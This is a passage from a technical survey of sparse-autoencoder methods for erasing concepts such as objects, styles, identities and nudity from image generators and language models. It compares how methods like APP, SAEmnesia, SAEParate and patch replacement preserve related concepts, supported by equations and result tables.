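A ranking still treats a feature the same way whenever it fires strongly enough. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* proposes attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP), which chooses a multiplier for each activation based on how likely that value is to have come from the target.

For each feature, APP first estimates how its activations are distributed for the target $C$ and for every other concept in the data. When the feature fires at a value $z$, the probability that the target is responsible is

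$$\pi(z) = \frac{p(z \mid C)}{\sum_{R} p(z \mid R)}$$

where the sum covers all the concepts, including the target. The multiplier is then

$$m(z) = 1 - \pi(z)$$

if $z$ lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the feature's average on the target. Outside this range, the estimates are unreliable and the multiplier is 1.

Suppose that the target and one neighbour use "face", with activations normally distributed around 5 for the target and 4 for the neighbour, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the other concepts never activate the feature at these values. An activation of 5 then has a $\pi$ of 0.62 and falls to 1.9, while an activation of 4 has a $\pi$ of 0.38 and falls to 2.5. The neighbour loses more than a third of its "face" activation, which is bad but much milder than a reversal. If 20 neighbours and the target all had the same distribution, $\pi$ would be 1/21 and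 each concept would lose about 5% of its activation.

APP can therefore leave a widely shared feature almost unchanged, but it can't fully protect one neighbour that closely resembles the target. The formula also assumes all concepts are equally common. If the target is rare in practice, most activations at an ambiguous value come from neighbours, and APP suppresses them too strongly.

Because the range is limited, if a feature's average activation is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, an activation of 8 passes through at full strength, even if only the target ever reaches it. An attacker might be able to exploit this with a prompt that activates the feature unusually strongly.

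#### Tests on language models

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* tests APP on Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1. The concepts are the labels in five text datasets: parts of speech, types of named entity, news topics, emotions, and the 14 categories of DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries.

The paper first measures how much the concepts overlap. For parts of speech, about 38% of the 80 most active neurons in Gemma were the same for all four concepts. In an SAE with 16,000 features, the figure was still about 18%. A separability score, which is 0 if a feature's activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap, shows the same improvement:

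| Dataset | Gemma's own neurons | SAE with 16,000 features | SAE with 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBpedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

In both SAEs, emotions are the hardest to separate, and the larger SAE hardly helps with them.

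To test whether better separation makes erasure more precise, the paper takes the drop in accuracy on the target concept and subtracts the average drop on the other concepts, then does the same for the model's confidence. It compares editing the SAE's features with editing the model's own neurons. APP did better with the SAE in 38 of 40 comparisons, and AURA, an earlier method that weakens each feature according to how well it tells the target from the other concepts, did better in all 40. Naive deactivation, which switches off the most active features completely and ignores how strongly they fire for other concepts, did better with the SAE in only 19 of 40, so the SAE gave it no consistent advantage.

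Among the methods tested, APP also caused the smallest rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. However, the accuracy measure averages over the other concepts, as SAeUron's score does, so one ruined neighbour could go unnoticed. The results are for labels such as "noun" or "sports news", and may not apply to people or objects in pictures. APP's multiplier never falls below 0, so APP can weaken a feature but not reverse it.

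### Which rule to use

If a few known neighbours must survive, subtraction is the safest choice, because a large number of unrelated concepts can't outweigh them. The score based on the worst neighbour has the same advantage and may suit cases where subtraction leaves too little to erase.

SAeUron's average works better when there are many other concepts and none is much closer to the target than the rest. Artistic styles seem to fit this description, and SAeUron gets its best results on them. The average also tolerates errors in the retain set, which subtraction does not. It is better to add close neighbours deliberately, or give them more weight, because a random sample of other concepts will contain few of them.

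Matched prompts work well for finding features of a quality that can be added to a sentence or taken out, such as nudity or blood. Once SNCE has found the features, one can scale the prompt's own activations instead of subtracting a fixed amount. That would spare prompts that don't use the features, but miss more of those that only hint at the target. Kim and Ghadiyaram's unfiltered version takes the least work and is useful for a quick trial, or when the target has no neighbours worth protecting.

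APP needs enough labelled examples of every concept it compares to estimate a distribution for each feature. It makes most sense when a shared feature fires at clearly different strengths for the target and its neighbours, and when weakening the target is enough.

These rules all select features after the SAE is trained, as Kim and colleagues describe for SAeUron, so none of them can separate concepts that the SAE has already merged. *SAEmnesia* changes the training so that each concept has one feature. According to its abstract, this makes the search for settings 96.67% smaller.

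Whichever rule is used, it is worth checking how strongly each selected feature fires for each neighbour separately before editing anything. Most of the activations needed will already have been computed during selection. For cats and dogs, this check would show the overlap in feature 17704 before any damaged images of cats were generated.

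## Training the autoencoder to keep related concepts apart

If cats and dogs share a feature for drawing heads, no ranking of features makes it possible to erase one animal completely and spare the other. The remaining option is to train a different SAE with separate features for each animal. Ordinary training does not favour this separation because it has no information about which vector belongs to which concept. Two recent methods add this information as labels taken from the prompts. For example, a vector recorded while the generator draws "a dog in cartoon style" gets the labels "dog" and "cartoon".

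### One labelled feature per concept

*SAEmnesia* reserves one feature for each concept. The plain-language summary of *SAEmnesia* for the ICML 2026 conference compares this to giving every idea its own labelled drawer. The method starts from an ordinary SAE. For each of the 20 objects and 50 styles in UnlearnCanvas, it finds the feature with the highest SAeUron score, then continues training with an extra loss that strengthens the link between the two:

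$$L_{\text{assign}} = -\frac{1}{|C_x|}\sum_{c \in C_x} \log \sigma(v_c)$$

Here $C_x$ is the set of labels of the vector $x$, $v_c$ is the value of concept $c$'s feature before the TopK rule, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A label adds 0.69 to the sum if its feature is at 0, but only 0.05 if it is at 3, so training raises the "dog" feature whenever the prompt mentions a dog. The full loss is

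$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} + 3\,(L_{\text{assign}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{decorr}}) + 0.01\,L_1$$

where $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{decorr}}$ is the average correlation between object features and style features, and $L_1$ penalises total activation. The balance between these terms matters. With a weight of 10 instead of 3, the generator produced completely white images.

Erasing a concept then means editing one feature, so only the multiplier needs tuning. With seven candidate multipliers, that takes seven trials per concept, compared with 210 when also trying every number of features from 1 to 30.

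The weakness lies in what $L_{\text{assign}}$ leaves out. When the image shows a cat, the loss raises the "cat" feature but does nothing to lower the "dog" feature. The penalty on total activation lowers all features alike, and the decorrelation term compares objects with styles, not cats with dogs. *SAEmnesia* lists interference between similar objects as a limitation. It also counts the denoising steps at which cats and dogs have the same top feature, for several versions of the training:

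| SAE | Steps with a shared top feature | Erasure accuracy | Retention of other objects | Retention of styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 10 | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% |
| SAEmnesia, main version | 10 | 94.65% | 91.39% | 88.48% |
| SAEmnesia, trained from scratch | 3 | 92.95% | 91.48% | 88.12% |
| Loss that also lowers all other features | 0 | 94.55% | 87.44% | 57.71% |
| Assignment loss applied after TopK | 0 | 66.85% | 96.76% | 92.95% |

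The main version shares a top feature as often as SAeUron does. Forcing all the other features down ends the sharing between cats and dogs, but it severely damages the styles, perhaps because an image needs features for both its style and its object. Training from scratch cuts the sharing by two-thirds and barely changes the averages.

It is also unclear whether SAEmnesia protects neighbours better than SAeUron. The SAeUron scores in this table come from a new run of its public checkpoints. Cywiński and Deja's published scores were 78.82%, 95.47% and 95.58%, and Kim and colleagues got nearly the same when they ran the official code. Compared with the published scores, SAEmnesia erases more but retains less, and its lead in the average of the three scores is about 1.6 points instead of 9.2. The SAeUron run in *SAEmnesia* may have used stronger multipliers, which would explain why it erased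 more and retained less than the published run.

Editing one feature was also not enough to remove nudity. The SAE had labels for "naked man" and "naked woman", and editing only the top feature left 47 NudeNet detections in images generated from the I2P prompts. Editing two features left 9. SAeUron left 18 in the same comparison and used 205 features.

### Separating whole patterns of activation

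Kim and colleagues' method, SAEParate, lets a concept use several features and instead trains the SAE so that different concepts produce different patterns of activation. For each image in a training batch and each denoising step, it builds one pattern:

1. Encode the vector at every image position $p$ into activations $z_p$, before the TopK rule.
2. Give each position a weight $\alpha_p$ in proportion to how much cross-attention it pays to the concept's words in the prompt. The weights add up to 1.
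3. Compute the weighted average $r = \sum_p \alpha_p z_p$.
4. Scale $r$ to length 1 and call the result $u$.

The weights keep the background out of the comparison. Without them, a lawn that appears behind both dogs and horses would count as part of each animal.

A contrastive loss then pulls together patterns with the same label and pushes the others apart. For pattern $a$, with $P(a)$ as the set of other patterns that have its label, the loss is

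$$L_a = -\frac{1}{|P(a)|}\sum_{b \in P(a)} \log \frac{\exp(u_a \cdot u_b / T)}{\sum_{c \neq a}\exp(u_a \cdot u_c / T)}$$

The inner product $u_a \cdot u_b$ is the cosine similarity of two patterns, and $T$ is a constant that Kim and colleagues set to 0.07. A small $T$ concentrates the push on the closest neighbours. If a dog's pattern has a similarity of 0.9 to a cat's and 0.7 to a sandwich's, the cat's term in the denominator is $e^{0.2/0.07} \approx 17$ times as large as the sandwich's.

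This loss penalizes shared features directly. SAE activations are never negative, so every feature that fires in both patterns adds a positive amount to the inner product, which is zero only if the patterns have no feature in common. In the earlier constructed example, "Bill Clinton" and "bearded man" share "man" and "face", and their similarity is $13/\sqrt{30 \times 14} \approx 0.63$. To bring it near zero, the SAE has to replace the shared "man" feature with separate ones for each concept.

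Switching off Clinton's features then leaves the bearded man intact, but may no longer leave a general man in Clinton's place. Absorption has the same effect on the target, but here the loss encourages it. Kim and colleagues don't test for this, though they suggest that combining their loss with other SAE designs could reduce absorption.

#### Near misses

For combinations such as "dogs in cartoon style", two patterns have the same label only if both the object and the style match. When only one matches, as with flowers in cartoon style or dogs in ink style, the loss multiplies those patterns' terms in the denominator by 4. Since $T \ln 4 \approx 0.10$, this has the same effect as raising their similarity to the target by about 0.10, so training separates them more strongly from the target.

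This version requires knowing the targets in advance. Training pulls together patterns with the same label only for the 50 combinations that Kim and colleagues plan to erase, and at least a fifth of every batch has to come from these combinations. All other combinations are used only as examples to push away from.

#### A more flexible encoder

In an ordinary encoder, a flat boundary limits where each feature can fire. Kim and colleagues add a hidden layer with a smooth nonlinear function, GELU, between two matrices:

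$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1(x-b)+b_1)+b_2\big)$$

The boundary can now curve around a neighbour that lies between two parts of the target. TopK still follows, and the decoder is still linear, so the formula for what a neighbour loses doesn't change.

SAEParate selects and edits features the same way SAeUron does, so the comparison is fairly clean. SAEParate needs far fewer features per object, with three for horses, trees and waterfalls where SAeUron uses 25 or 30. Its multipliers are also mostly much milder.

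When the target is a single object, SAEParate raises erasure accuracy from SAeUron's 78.82% to 95.20%, while retention hardly changes, at 95.91% for other objects and 94.26% for styles. Training SAeUron for 40 epochs, the same number as SAEParate, instead of five did not improve its results. SAEParate's gains for neighbours appear only in tests where the neighbours closely resemble the target.

### Dogs in cartoon style

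The combination test in UnlearnCanvas covers 50 pairs of an object and a style. Kim and colleagues compared three SAEs:

| Score | SAeUron | SAEmnesia, adapted | SAEParate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target combination erased | 63.0% | 81.0% | 94.1% |
| Other objects in the same style | 17.0% | 59.6% | 93.5% |
| Same object in other styles | 75.8% | 11.2% | 91.7% |
| Neither in common | 71.9% | 54.6% | 98.8% |

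SAeUron mostly destroys the style, and SAEmnesia mostly destroys the object. SAEmnesia's failure is consistent with its loss function. It rewards a feature labelled "dogs in cartoon style" for firing on cartoon dogs but does not penalise the feature for firing on other dogs, so a general dog feature can satisfy the loss.

SAEmnesia was not designed for this test, though. To adapt it, Kim and colleagues gave each pair its own feature and turned off the term that separates objects from styles. They trained it on the same activations as SAEParate and tuned its multiplier for each target, so the comparison is reasonable. But a version adapted by its own developers might do better.

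The test prompts were new, but they used the same combinations as SAEParate's training data, where the loss had pushed the near misses away from the targets. When Kim and colleagues reworded the test prompts with synonyms and descriptions of the styles, erasure accuracy fell from 86.2% to 81.3% and retention stayed the same. This check used an SAE trained on an eighth of the prompts, which explains the lower starting accuracy.

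#### Stronger multipliers

Kim and colleagues also applied one setting to all the combinations and varied its strength. These are the results for the strictest cut-off, which selects about one feature per target:

| Strength $\gamma$ | Target erased | Other objects, same style | Same object, other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 61.4% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| −3 | 86.6% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| −5 | 92.8% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
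| −11 | 96.8% | 83.5% | 83.5% |

The constant $\gamma$ works as in SAeUron. Changing it from −1 to −11 increased erasure of the target by 35 points and lowered the score on neighbours by only 4.5 points. Selecting about ten features instead of one made little difference.

Only the trend in this table is reliable. Its highest retention is 88.0%, at the mildest setting, but retention was 93.5% and 91.7% in the main test, where the settings were mostly stronger. Stronger suppression lowered retention in this table, so the two sets of results probably come from different SAEs or test conditions.

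### Golden Retrievers and other breeds

Dog breeds are closer to each other than most of the pairs above. For this test, Kim and colleagues used only two labels, one for Golden Retrievers and one shared by 13 other breeds. This makes the method much easier to apply, because the neighbours don't need separate labels.

They also compared SAEParate with TRUST, which fine-tunes the generator. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, designed TRUST to change as few weights as possible. It works in a loop:

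1. Generate an image of the target and compute its CLIP score.
2. Find the cross-attention weights that affect this score most, meaning those whose gradient is more than two standard deviations above the average.
3. Update only these weights, with one loss that weakens their influence on the target and another that preserves the model's predictions on other images.
4. Find the important weights again before the next update.

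The last step is the main difference from SalUn, which selects its weights once. Mansi and colleagues found that the set of selected weights changes after every update, so a fixed selection soon becomes outdated.

| Method | Golden Retrievers erased | Other breeds retained |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 75.0% | 33.1% |
| TRUST | 100.0% | 68.8% |
| SAEParate | 100.0% | 77.2% |

SAEParate more than doubles SAeUron's retention. Its pictures of other breeds also stayed closer to their references, with an FID of 112 compared with 214 for SAeUron. SAEParate's lead over TRUST is much smaller, and Kim and colleagues don't say which of TRUST's two losses they used or how they tuned it. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary SAE is a poor choice for erasing one breed, but it is weaker evidence that an SAE is better than careful fine-tuning.

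Even with SAEParate, nearly a quarter of the pictures of related breeds failed. All 13 breeds were in the retain group during training, so this result applies only to neighbours included in training. The comparison doesn't include the unedited model's score on these breeds, so some of the failures may be unrelated to the edit.

### Naked men and naked women

The third test treats "naked man" and "naked woman" as separate targets. It uses Stable Diffusion v1.4, with an SAE trained on 5,000 COCO captions and a small number of prompts for the two targets. The table counts NudeNet detections of exposed breasts and genitalia on sexual prompts from I2P:

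| Edit | Female detections | Male detections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 340 | 14 |
| SAeUron, target "naked woman" | 253 | 19 |
| SAEParate, target "naked woman" | 89 | 14 |
| SAeUron, target "naked man" | 242 | 15 |
| SAEParate, target "naked man" | 266 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues report 100% erasure of men when men are the target and 100% retention of men when women are. Both percentages are based on only 14 baseline detections, so the female counts are more informative. SAEParate removed about three-quarters of the female detections when women were the target, but it also removed 22% of them when men were the target. This is only slightly less than the 29% that SAeUron removed when men were the target.

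The 89 remaining detections would also be too many for anyone who wants to remove nudity altogether. The experiment is better evidence that SAEParate can distinguish two close concepts than that it makes a generator safe.

### How much the features still overlap

Kim and colleagues compared the sets of features that the two SAEs select for different concepts. For the objects they show in an early version of the paper, SAEParate's sets had no feature in common. Across all the objects and combinations, SAEParate's sets shared considerably fewer features than SAeUron's. The highest cosine similarity between the directions in one concept's set and those in another's was also lower for SAEParate.

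Both results are partly due to the smaller sets. Two sets of 30 features allow 900 pairs, while two sets of three allow nine, so the larger sets have more chances to contain a match or a pair of similar directions. A fair comparison would select the same number of features from both SAEs.

Erasing a concept can still harm a neighbour even when the feature sets selected for the two concepts don't overlap. For example, the features selected for dogs may still fire weakly on cats.

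A third measure looks at all the features. Kim and colleagues average the activation patterns for each concept and compare the averages. The similarity between concepts fell from 0.73 in the ordinary SAE to 0.06 in SAEParate. The ablation, which used an eighth of the training prompts, shows where this comes from:

| SAE | Similarity between concepts | Erasure accuracy | Retention of other objects | Retention of styles |
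|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.73 | 58.14% | 96.74% | 97.45% |
| GELU layer only | 0.64 | 47.55% | 96.69% | 97.53% |
| Contrastive loss only | 0.71 | 83.82% | 95.23% | 91.55% |
| Both | 0.06 | 95.59% | 96.48% | 93.46% |

The contrastive loss alone produced about two-thirds of the gain in erasure, yet it hardly changed the similarity between the concepts' average patterns. The hidden layer did not help by itself, but it allowed the loss to separate the patterns. None of the changes improved retention on single objects, and most slightly lowered retention of styles.

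When Kim and colleagues replaced the attention weights with equal weights for every image position, erasure accuracy fell from 95.59% to 79.41%, while retention improved slightly. Varying the weight of the contrastive loss between 0.1 and 0.5 made little difference.

### Concepts without a label

The most important limit of supervised training appears when the SAE has no label for the target. Kim and colleagues and *SAEmnesia* both repeated Cywiński and Deja's test, in which an SAE trains on 25 styles and then has to erase the other 25:

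| SAE | Unseen style erased | Other styles retained |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 51.00% | 67.38% |
| SAEmnesia | 53.07% | 69.93% |
| SAEParate | 72.60% | 68.49% |

SAEParate erases unseen styles much better than SAeUron, but almost a third of the pictures in other styles still fail. Labels on 25 styles did almost nothing to help preserve the neighbours of the remaining 25.

Kim and colleagues also claim that their method retains objects better than SAeUron across all 50 styles, with 97.40% against 80.74%. The 80.74% figure is hard to reconcile with their own table, where SAeUron retains more than 98% of objects on each half of the styles.

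#### Several targets in a row

SAEParate avoids the collapse in retention that occurred with SAeUron as targets accumulated. After the same five objects were erased, average retention was 87.67% with SAEParate and 4.96% with SAeUron. The edits still interfere with each other, however. Erasure accuracy for architecture started at 96.08%, fell to 70.59% when bears were added, and ended at 98.04%. Erasing a new target can therefore partly restore an earlier one, so the earlier targets need to be retested after each addition.

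In a different sequence of nine objects, SAEmnesia reached 92.4% erasure and 60.9% retention, compared with 64% and 48.4% for SAeUron. Losses still added up over the sequence, even though SAEmnesia uses a single feature for each concept.

#### A Matryoshka SAE as an alternative

A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested parts of its dictionary, needs no labels. Kim and colleagues tested one in the image generator with an eighth of the training prompts. It raised erasure accuracy from 58.14% to 81.18%, more than half the gain SAEParate made in the same setting. Retention fell slightly for other objects, to 95.61%, and more for styles, to 91.06%.

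Adding SAEParate's loss to the Matryoshka SAE gave 93.14% erasure, with retention of 97.43% and 94.39%, which is about as good as SAEParate alone. The Matryoshka design looks like a sensible first attempt for someone without labels, but there are no results for it on the breeds or the style-object pairs, where neighbours are most at risk.

### The price of separation

Both methods need labelled activations for the target and for every neighbour that the training should protect. In UnlearnCanvas, labelling takes no extra work because every prompt names its object and style. For a real request, someone has to list the neighbours and write prompts for them before training starts. The labels don't protect a neighbour that someone thinks of later, and adding it properly requires retraining.

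Training SAEParate took 46 hours for objects, 20 for styles and 69 for combinations on one NVIDIA B200, a large data-centre GPU. Using the trained SAE adds about 2% to the time needed to generate an image. Each SAEmnesia training step takes about five times as long as an ordinary one.

SAEParate also reconstructs the activations less accurately. With the same number of training steps, the unexplained share of the variance rose from 0.172 to 0.217. The edit adds the reconstruction error back, so this loss of accuracy doesn't directly harm neighbouring concepts. But it limits erasure, because the edit can't remove any part of the target concept that lies in the error.

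The number of labels is another limit. *SAEmnesia* used 70 concepts and predicts difficulties with 20,000 or more. Just 20 objects in 50 styles make 1,000 combinations. If each combination needed its own features, SAEParate's dictionary of 20,480 features would have about 20 for each.

Neither method has yet shown better retention on newer image generators. In both tests, the supervised SAE erased more than an ordinary SAE but kept less of the neighbouring concepts. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, SAEParate raised erasure accuracy from 43.3% to 71.7%, but retention fell from 70.8% to 60.3%. On SDXL Turbo, SAEmnesia raised erasure from 13.92% to 63.63%, but retention fell from 85.55% to 45.15%. The absolute values are unreliable because the classifiers in both tests were trained on Stable Diffusion v1.5 images.

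### Does the SAE find the model's concepts or learn the labels?

An ordinary SAE is trained only on the model's activations, so its features reflect, however imperfectly, how the model represents images. Training with labels may instead produce a classifier that recognises "dogs in cartoon style" whether or not the model represents this combination separately.

Some of the evidence suggests that the SAE is acting as a classifier. Cats and dogs look alike, and an SAE that gives them almost unrelated patterns no longer reflects that similarity. The patterns also became distinct only after Kim and colleagues added the hidden layer, which suggests that the separation is not easy to read from the activations. *SAEmnesia* shows that one feature per object identifies the object about as well as all features together. But its loss trains the features to do this, so the result doesn't show that the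 generator relies on a single direction.

However, erasing a concept takes more than recognising it. The edit changes the picture through the decoder's directions, so the generator has to respond to them. SAEParate removes the cartoon dog and keeps the cartoon flowers, so its directions must carry something the generator uses, though they need not be the generator's own concepts. A classifier that detected the target and then pushed the activations in any direction that ruins a dog would also remove the dog and keep the flowers. The encoder would then work much like the gate in Tian and colleagues' method, but at every image position.

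A simple control could help decide between these explanations. It would train an ordinary classifier on the same labelled activations to detect the target, then subtract the average difference between the target and its near misses wherever the classifier fires. If this preserved as many cartoon flowers and other breeds as SAEParate does, the dictionary of features would add little. Neither paper reports this control.

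Whether the SAE's features match the model's own concepts or only act as a classifier matters most for neighbours that nobody labelled. If they match, erasing one dog breed should also leave an unlisted breed intact, whereas a classifier is unreliable on breeds it wasn't trained on. The results on unseen styles are closer to the classifier case. Anyone who trains an SAE this way should therefore keep a few close neighbours out of the training data and test on those.

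## How hard to suppress, and where

Even when features are well separated, the damage to neighbouring concepts depends on how the edit uses those features. Most methods scale the chosen features or subtract a direction from the activations. Others use the features only to locate the target in the image or to guide a change to the model's weights.

### Zeroing, reversing and subtracting

A multiplier of 0 removes only what the features in $S$ contain. Traces of the target remain in other features and in the reconstruction error, which SAeUron adds back. Suppose a later layer detects the target by projecting the vector onto the direction of feature $i$, and these traces contribute $\rho$. After the edit, the layer gets

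$$m z_i + \rho$$

which is zero when $m = -\rho/z_i$. If the feature fires at 4 and the traces contribute 2, the best multiplier is −0.5. Zeroing leaves 2, while a multiplier of −5 overshoots to −18. Nobody knows $\rho$ in advance, and it varies between prompts, so developers try negative values until the target disappears.

Zeroing can be too weak. *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the target features' activations in HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model, and the nudity rate fell only from 68.13% to 51.30%. Zeroing has also worked poorly in language models, as the next section describes.

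Zeroing features worked much better in *PEAK*. Zeroing six features in Stable Diffusion v1.4 cut NudeNet's detections of armpits from 115 to 4, of bellies from 132 to 1 and of breasts from 283 to 2. The SAE has only 1,280 features, one for each dimension of the layer, so each feature may cover more of the target than it would in a larger dictionary. Zeroing just the two armpit features had side effects, lowering the belly count to 90 and the breast count to 194.

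In SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja multiply a constant $\gamma$ by each feature's average activation on the target. With $\gamma$ = −5, a feature that averages 0.2 is multiplied by −1, and one that averages 3 is multiplied by −15. A shared feature such as "man" activates strongly on the target, so it gets one of the strongest reversals if it stays in $S$. A gate like Tian and colleagues' reconstruction-error test turns suppression off only for prompts it classifies as harmless.

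#### Subtracting only what is there

Fixed subtraction, as in Kim and Ghadiyaram's method, removes the same vector from every prompt. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, adapt the amount to each token. They average the feature activations at each token position, once over prompts that name the target and once over all other prompts. The difference between the two averages, restricted to 48 selected features and scaled to length 1, gives a direction $u$. With $\mu^r$ as the average over the other prompts, the edit is

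$$z' = z - s\,\max\big((z-\mu^r)\cdot u,\ 0\big)\,u, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

At $s = 1$, this removes the amount by which the token exceeds the other prompts' average along $u$. A token at or below that average stays unchanged, and no permitted setting can push a token below it.

The table shows these edits applied to the earlier example, assuming that $S$ mistakenly includes "man" as well as Clinton's identity. For the last row, the other prompts average 1 for "man" and 0 for the identity.

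| Edit | Clinton's identity (was 4) | "man" in the bearded man (was 3) | Clinton's identity in the bearded man (was 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplier −1 | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| Multiplier −5 | −20 | −15 | 0 |
| Fixed subtraction, full strength | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Adaptive subtraction, $s = 1$ | 0 | 2.6 | −0.8 |

Adaptive subtraction does the least harm here, though it still gives the bearded man a negative amount of an identity he never had.

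Shivam and colleagues erased eight celebrities one at a time and checked four neighbours for each, such as Biden and Trump for Obama. They then measured how closely each face matched the unedited model's version. The average similarity was 0.160 for targets and 0.760 for neighbours, counting only pictures where the software found a face. On a score that subtracts the damage to neighbours from the change in the target's face, their method scored 0.636, SAeUron 0.300 and Kim and Ghadiyaram's fixed subtraction −0.077.

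The adaptive rule also works without an SAE. Applied directly to the text encoder's activations, it erased slightly more (0.399 against 0.387), but the neighbours' face similarity fell from 0.848 to 0.722. This is some of the better evidence that the SAE itself protects neighbours. The directions for Ronaldo and Messi overlap more than most, and Shivam and colleagues warn that erasing one may still affect the other, though their averages don't show by how much.

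### Activations outside the model's normal range

Strong multipliers also make the activation vector longer. With orthogonal directions, a multiplier of −1 leaves the length unchanged, but −10 changes Clinton's identity activation from 4 to −40 and increases the length of his vector from about 5.5 to about 40. That length may be well outside the model's normal range.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, measured how often this happens. They generated one image of every object in UnlearnCanvas and recorded the activations at the patches where the SAE detected the object. They repeated this with erasure switched on, at the weakest, median and strongest multipliers in use.

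They tested four SAEs. Two were those of SAeUron and of SAEmnesia, an earlier method by Cassano and several of the same colleagues. The third, G-SAE, also trains with labels and comes from work on language models. The fourth belongs to SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator. These are the results at the median multiplier, with the share of erased images that had visible artefacts:

| SAE | Values outside the original distribution | Vector lengths outside the original distribution | Images with artefacts |
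|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Lengths that were originally around 100 reached 1,000 after the edit. Without any erasure, only 1% to 2% of the images had artefacts.

To count artefacts, Cassano and colleagues asked a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, to reject images with a blob that breaks the surrounding style, an almost uniform colour, or a ghostly silhouette. The model was too lenient, rejecting 39.5% of SAEmnesia's pictures in a sample of 150 images, whereas the majority of 18 human judges rejected 90.7%.

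When SAeUron and SAEmnesia were used to erase horses, for example, weak multipliers erased the horse only partly and strong ones caused severe artefacts. Tuning for erasure accuracy favours strong multipliers, because a grey blob counts as a successful removal. The same problem affects SAEmnesia's results on nudity, where Qwen2-VL found artefacts in 98% of the images after the one-feature edit.

The measurements don't prove that out-of-range activations cause the artefacts. G-SAE moved the length of almost every vector out of range but produced the fewest artefacts. A simple control would be to rescale each edited vector to its original length and check whether the artefacts disappear, but Cassano and colleagues don't report one.

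### Replacing patches instead of editing features

Cassano and colleagues conclude that SAE features are good detectors but poor controls. Their alternative, patch embedding replacement (PER), uses the features only to find the target. At every denoising step, a patch $p$ counts as part of the target if at least one feature in $S$ fires above its average $\mu_i$ over the whole dataset:

$$M_p = 1 \quad \text{if } z_{p,i} > \mu_i \text{ for some } i \in S$$

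PER then overwrites each detected patch with the activation vector of a randomly chosen undetected patch in the same image. It normally overwrites adjacent patches too, because traces of an object spread beyond its outline. If the features detect the target in every patch, PER replaces the image's activations with random noise.

Every copied vector comes from the model's own computation, so its values stay in a normal range even though it is now in an unusual place. There is also no multiplier to tune. The table shows the results for objects in UnlearnCanvas:

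| SAE and edit | Erasure accuracy | Retention of other objects | Retention of styles | Average | Images with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, multiplier | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% | 82.29% | 57.0% |
| SAeUron, PER | 85.37% | 81.14% | 86.55% | 84.35% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia, multiplier | 94.65% | 91.39% | 88.48% | 91.51% | 49.8% |
| SAEmnesia, PER | 91.37% | 91.92% | 97.97% | 93.45% | 15.5% |
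| G-SAE, multiplier | 78.14% | 96.14% | 95.56% | 89.94% | 43.1% |
| G-SAE, PER | 94.02% | 96.11% | 95.87% | 95.33% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo, multiplier | 13.92% | 85.55% | – | 49.74% | 61.0% |
| SDXL Turbo, PER | 14.41% | 86.06% | – | 50.24% | 8.0% |

Human judges preferred PER's pictures to those made with SAEmnesia's multipliers in 74.8% of 1,183 judgements, preferred SAEmnesia's in 3.6%, and rated both bad in most of the rest. Pictures of other objects also improved, with FID falling from 50.56 to 34.88 for SAeUron and from 40.82 to 33.35 for SAEmnesia.

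The gains in retention are less impressive. With PER, retention of other objects, the measure closest to the neighbour problem, fell by more than four points for SAeUron and hardly changed for the other SAEs. PER helped styles much more, probably because a patch copied from the same picture has the same style. SAeUron's starting scores also come from the weak rerun described earlier. Its published scores average 89.96%, above the 84.35% with PER. On SDXL Turbo, neither edit erased much, although the classifier was unreliable there.

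### How shared features damage neighbours under PER

PER removes the multiplier but still depends on $S$. If $S$ contains a shared feature, the detector fires on neighbours too, and PER overwrites their patches completely, whether the feature fires far above its average or barely above it. Zeroing "man" would remove 9/14 of the bearded man's squared length and leave his face and beard, but with the same feature in $S$, PER would overwrite his whole vector.

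Using more features makes false detections more likely, because one feature firing is enough to mark a patch. If each of 25 features wrongly fired on 1% of a neighbour's patches, independently of the others, together they would mark 22% of those patches. This may be why PER preserved other objects better with SAEmnesia, which uses a single feature for each object, than with SAeUron.

The padding results also suggest that false detections matter. The prompts for retention don't mention the target, so a perfect detector would find nothing and padding would have no effect. With SAEmnesia, however, retention of other objects fell as the padding grew:

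| Padding around each detection | Erasure accuracy | Retention of other objects | Retention of styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.84% | 95.73% | 99.28% |
| 1 patch | 91.37% | 91.92% | 97.97% |
| 2 patches | 93.92% | 85.16% | 96.02% |

With G-SAE, PER reached 93.33% erasure without any padding, so a better detector can avoid much of this trade-off.

In one comparison, copying the nearest clean patch instead of a random one raised retention of other objects from 95.73% to 96.25%. It also lowered erasure accuracy from 77.84% to 59.51%, probably because the nearest patches still contain traces of the target.

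#### A rider on a horse

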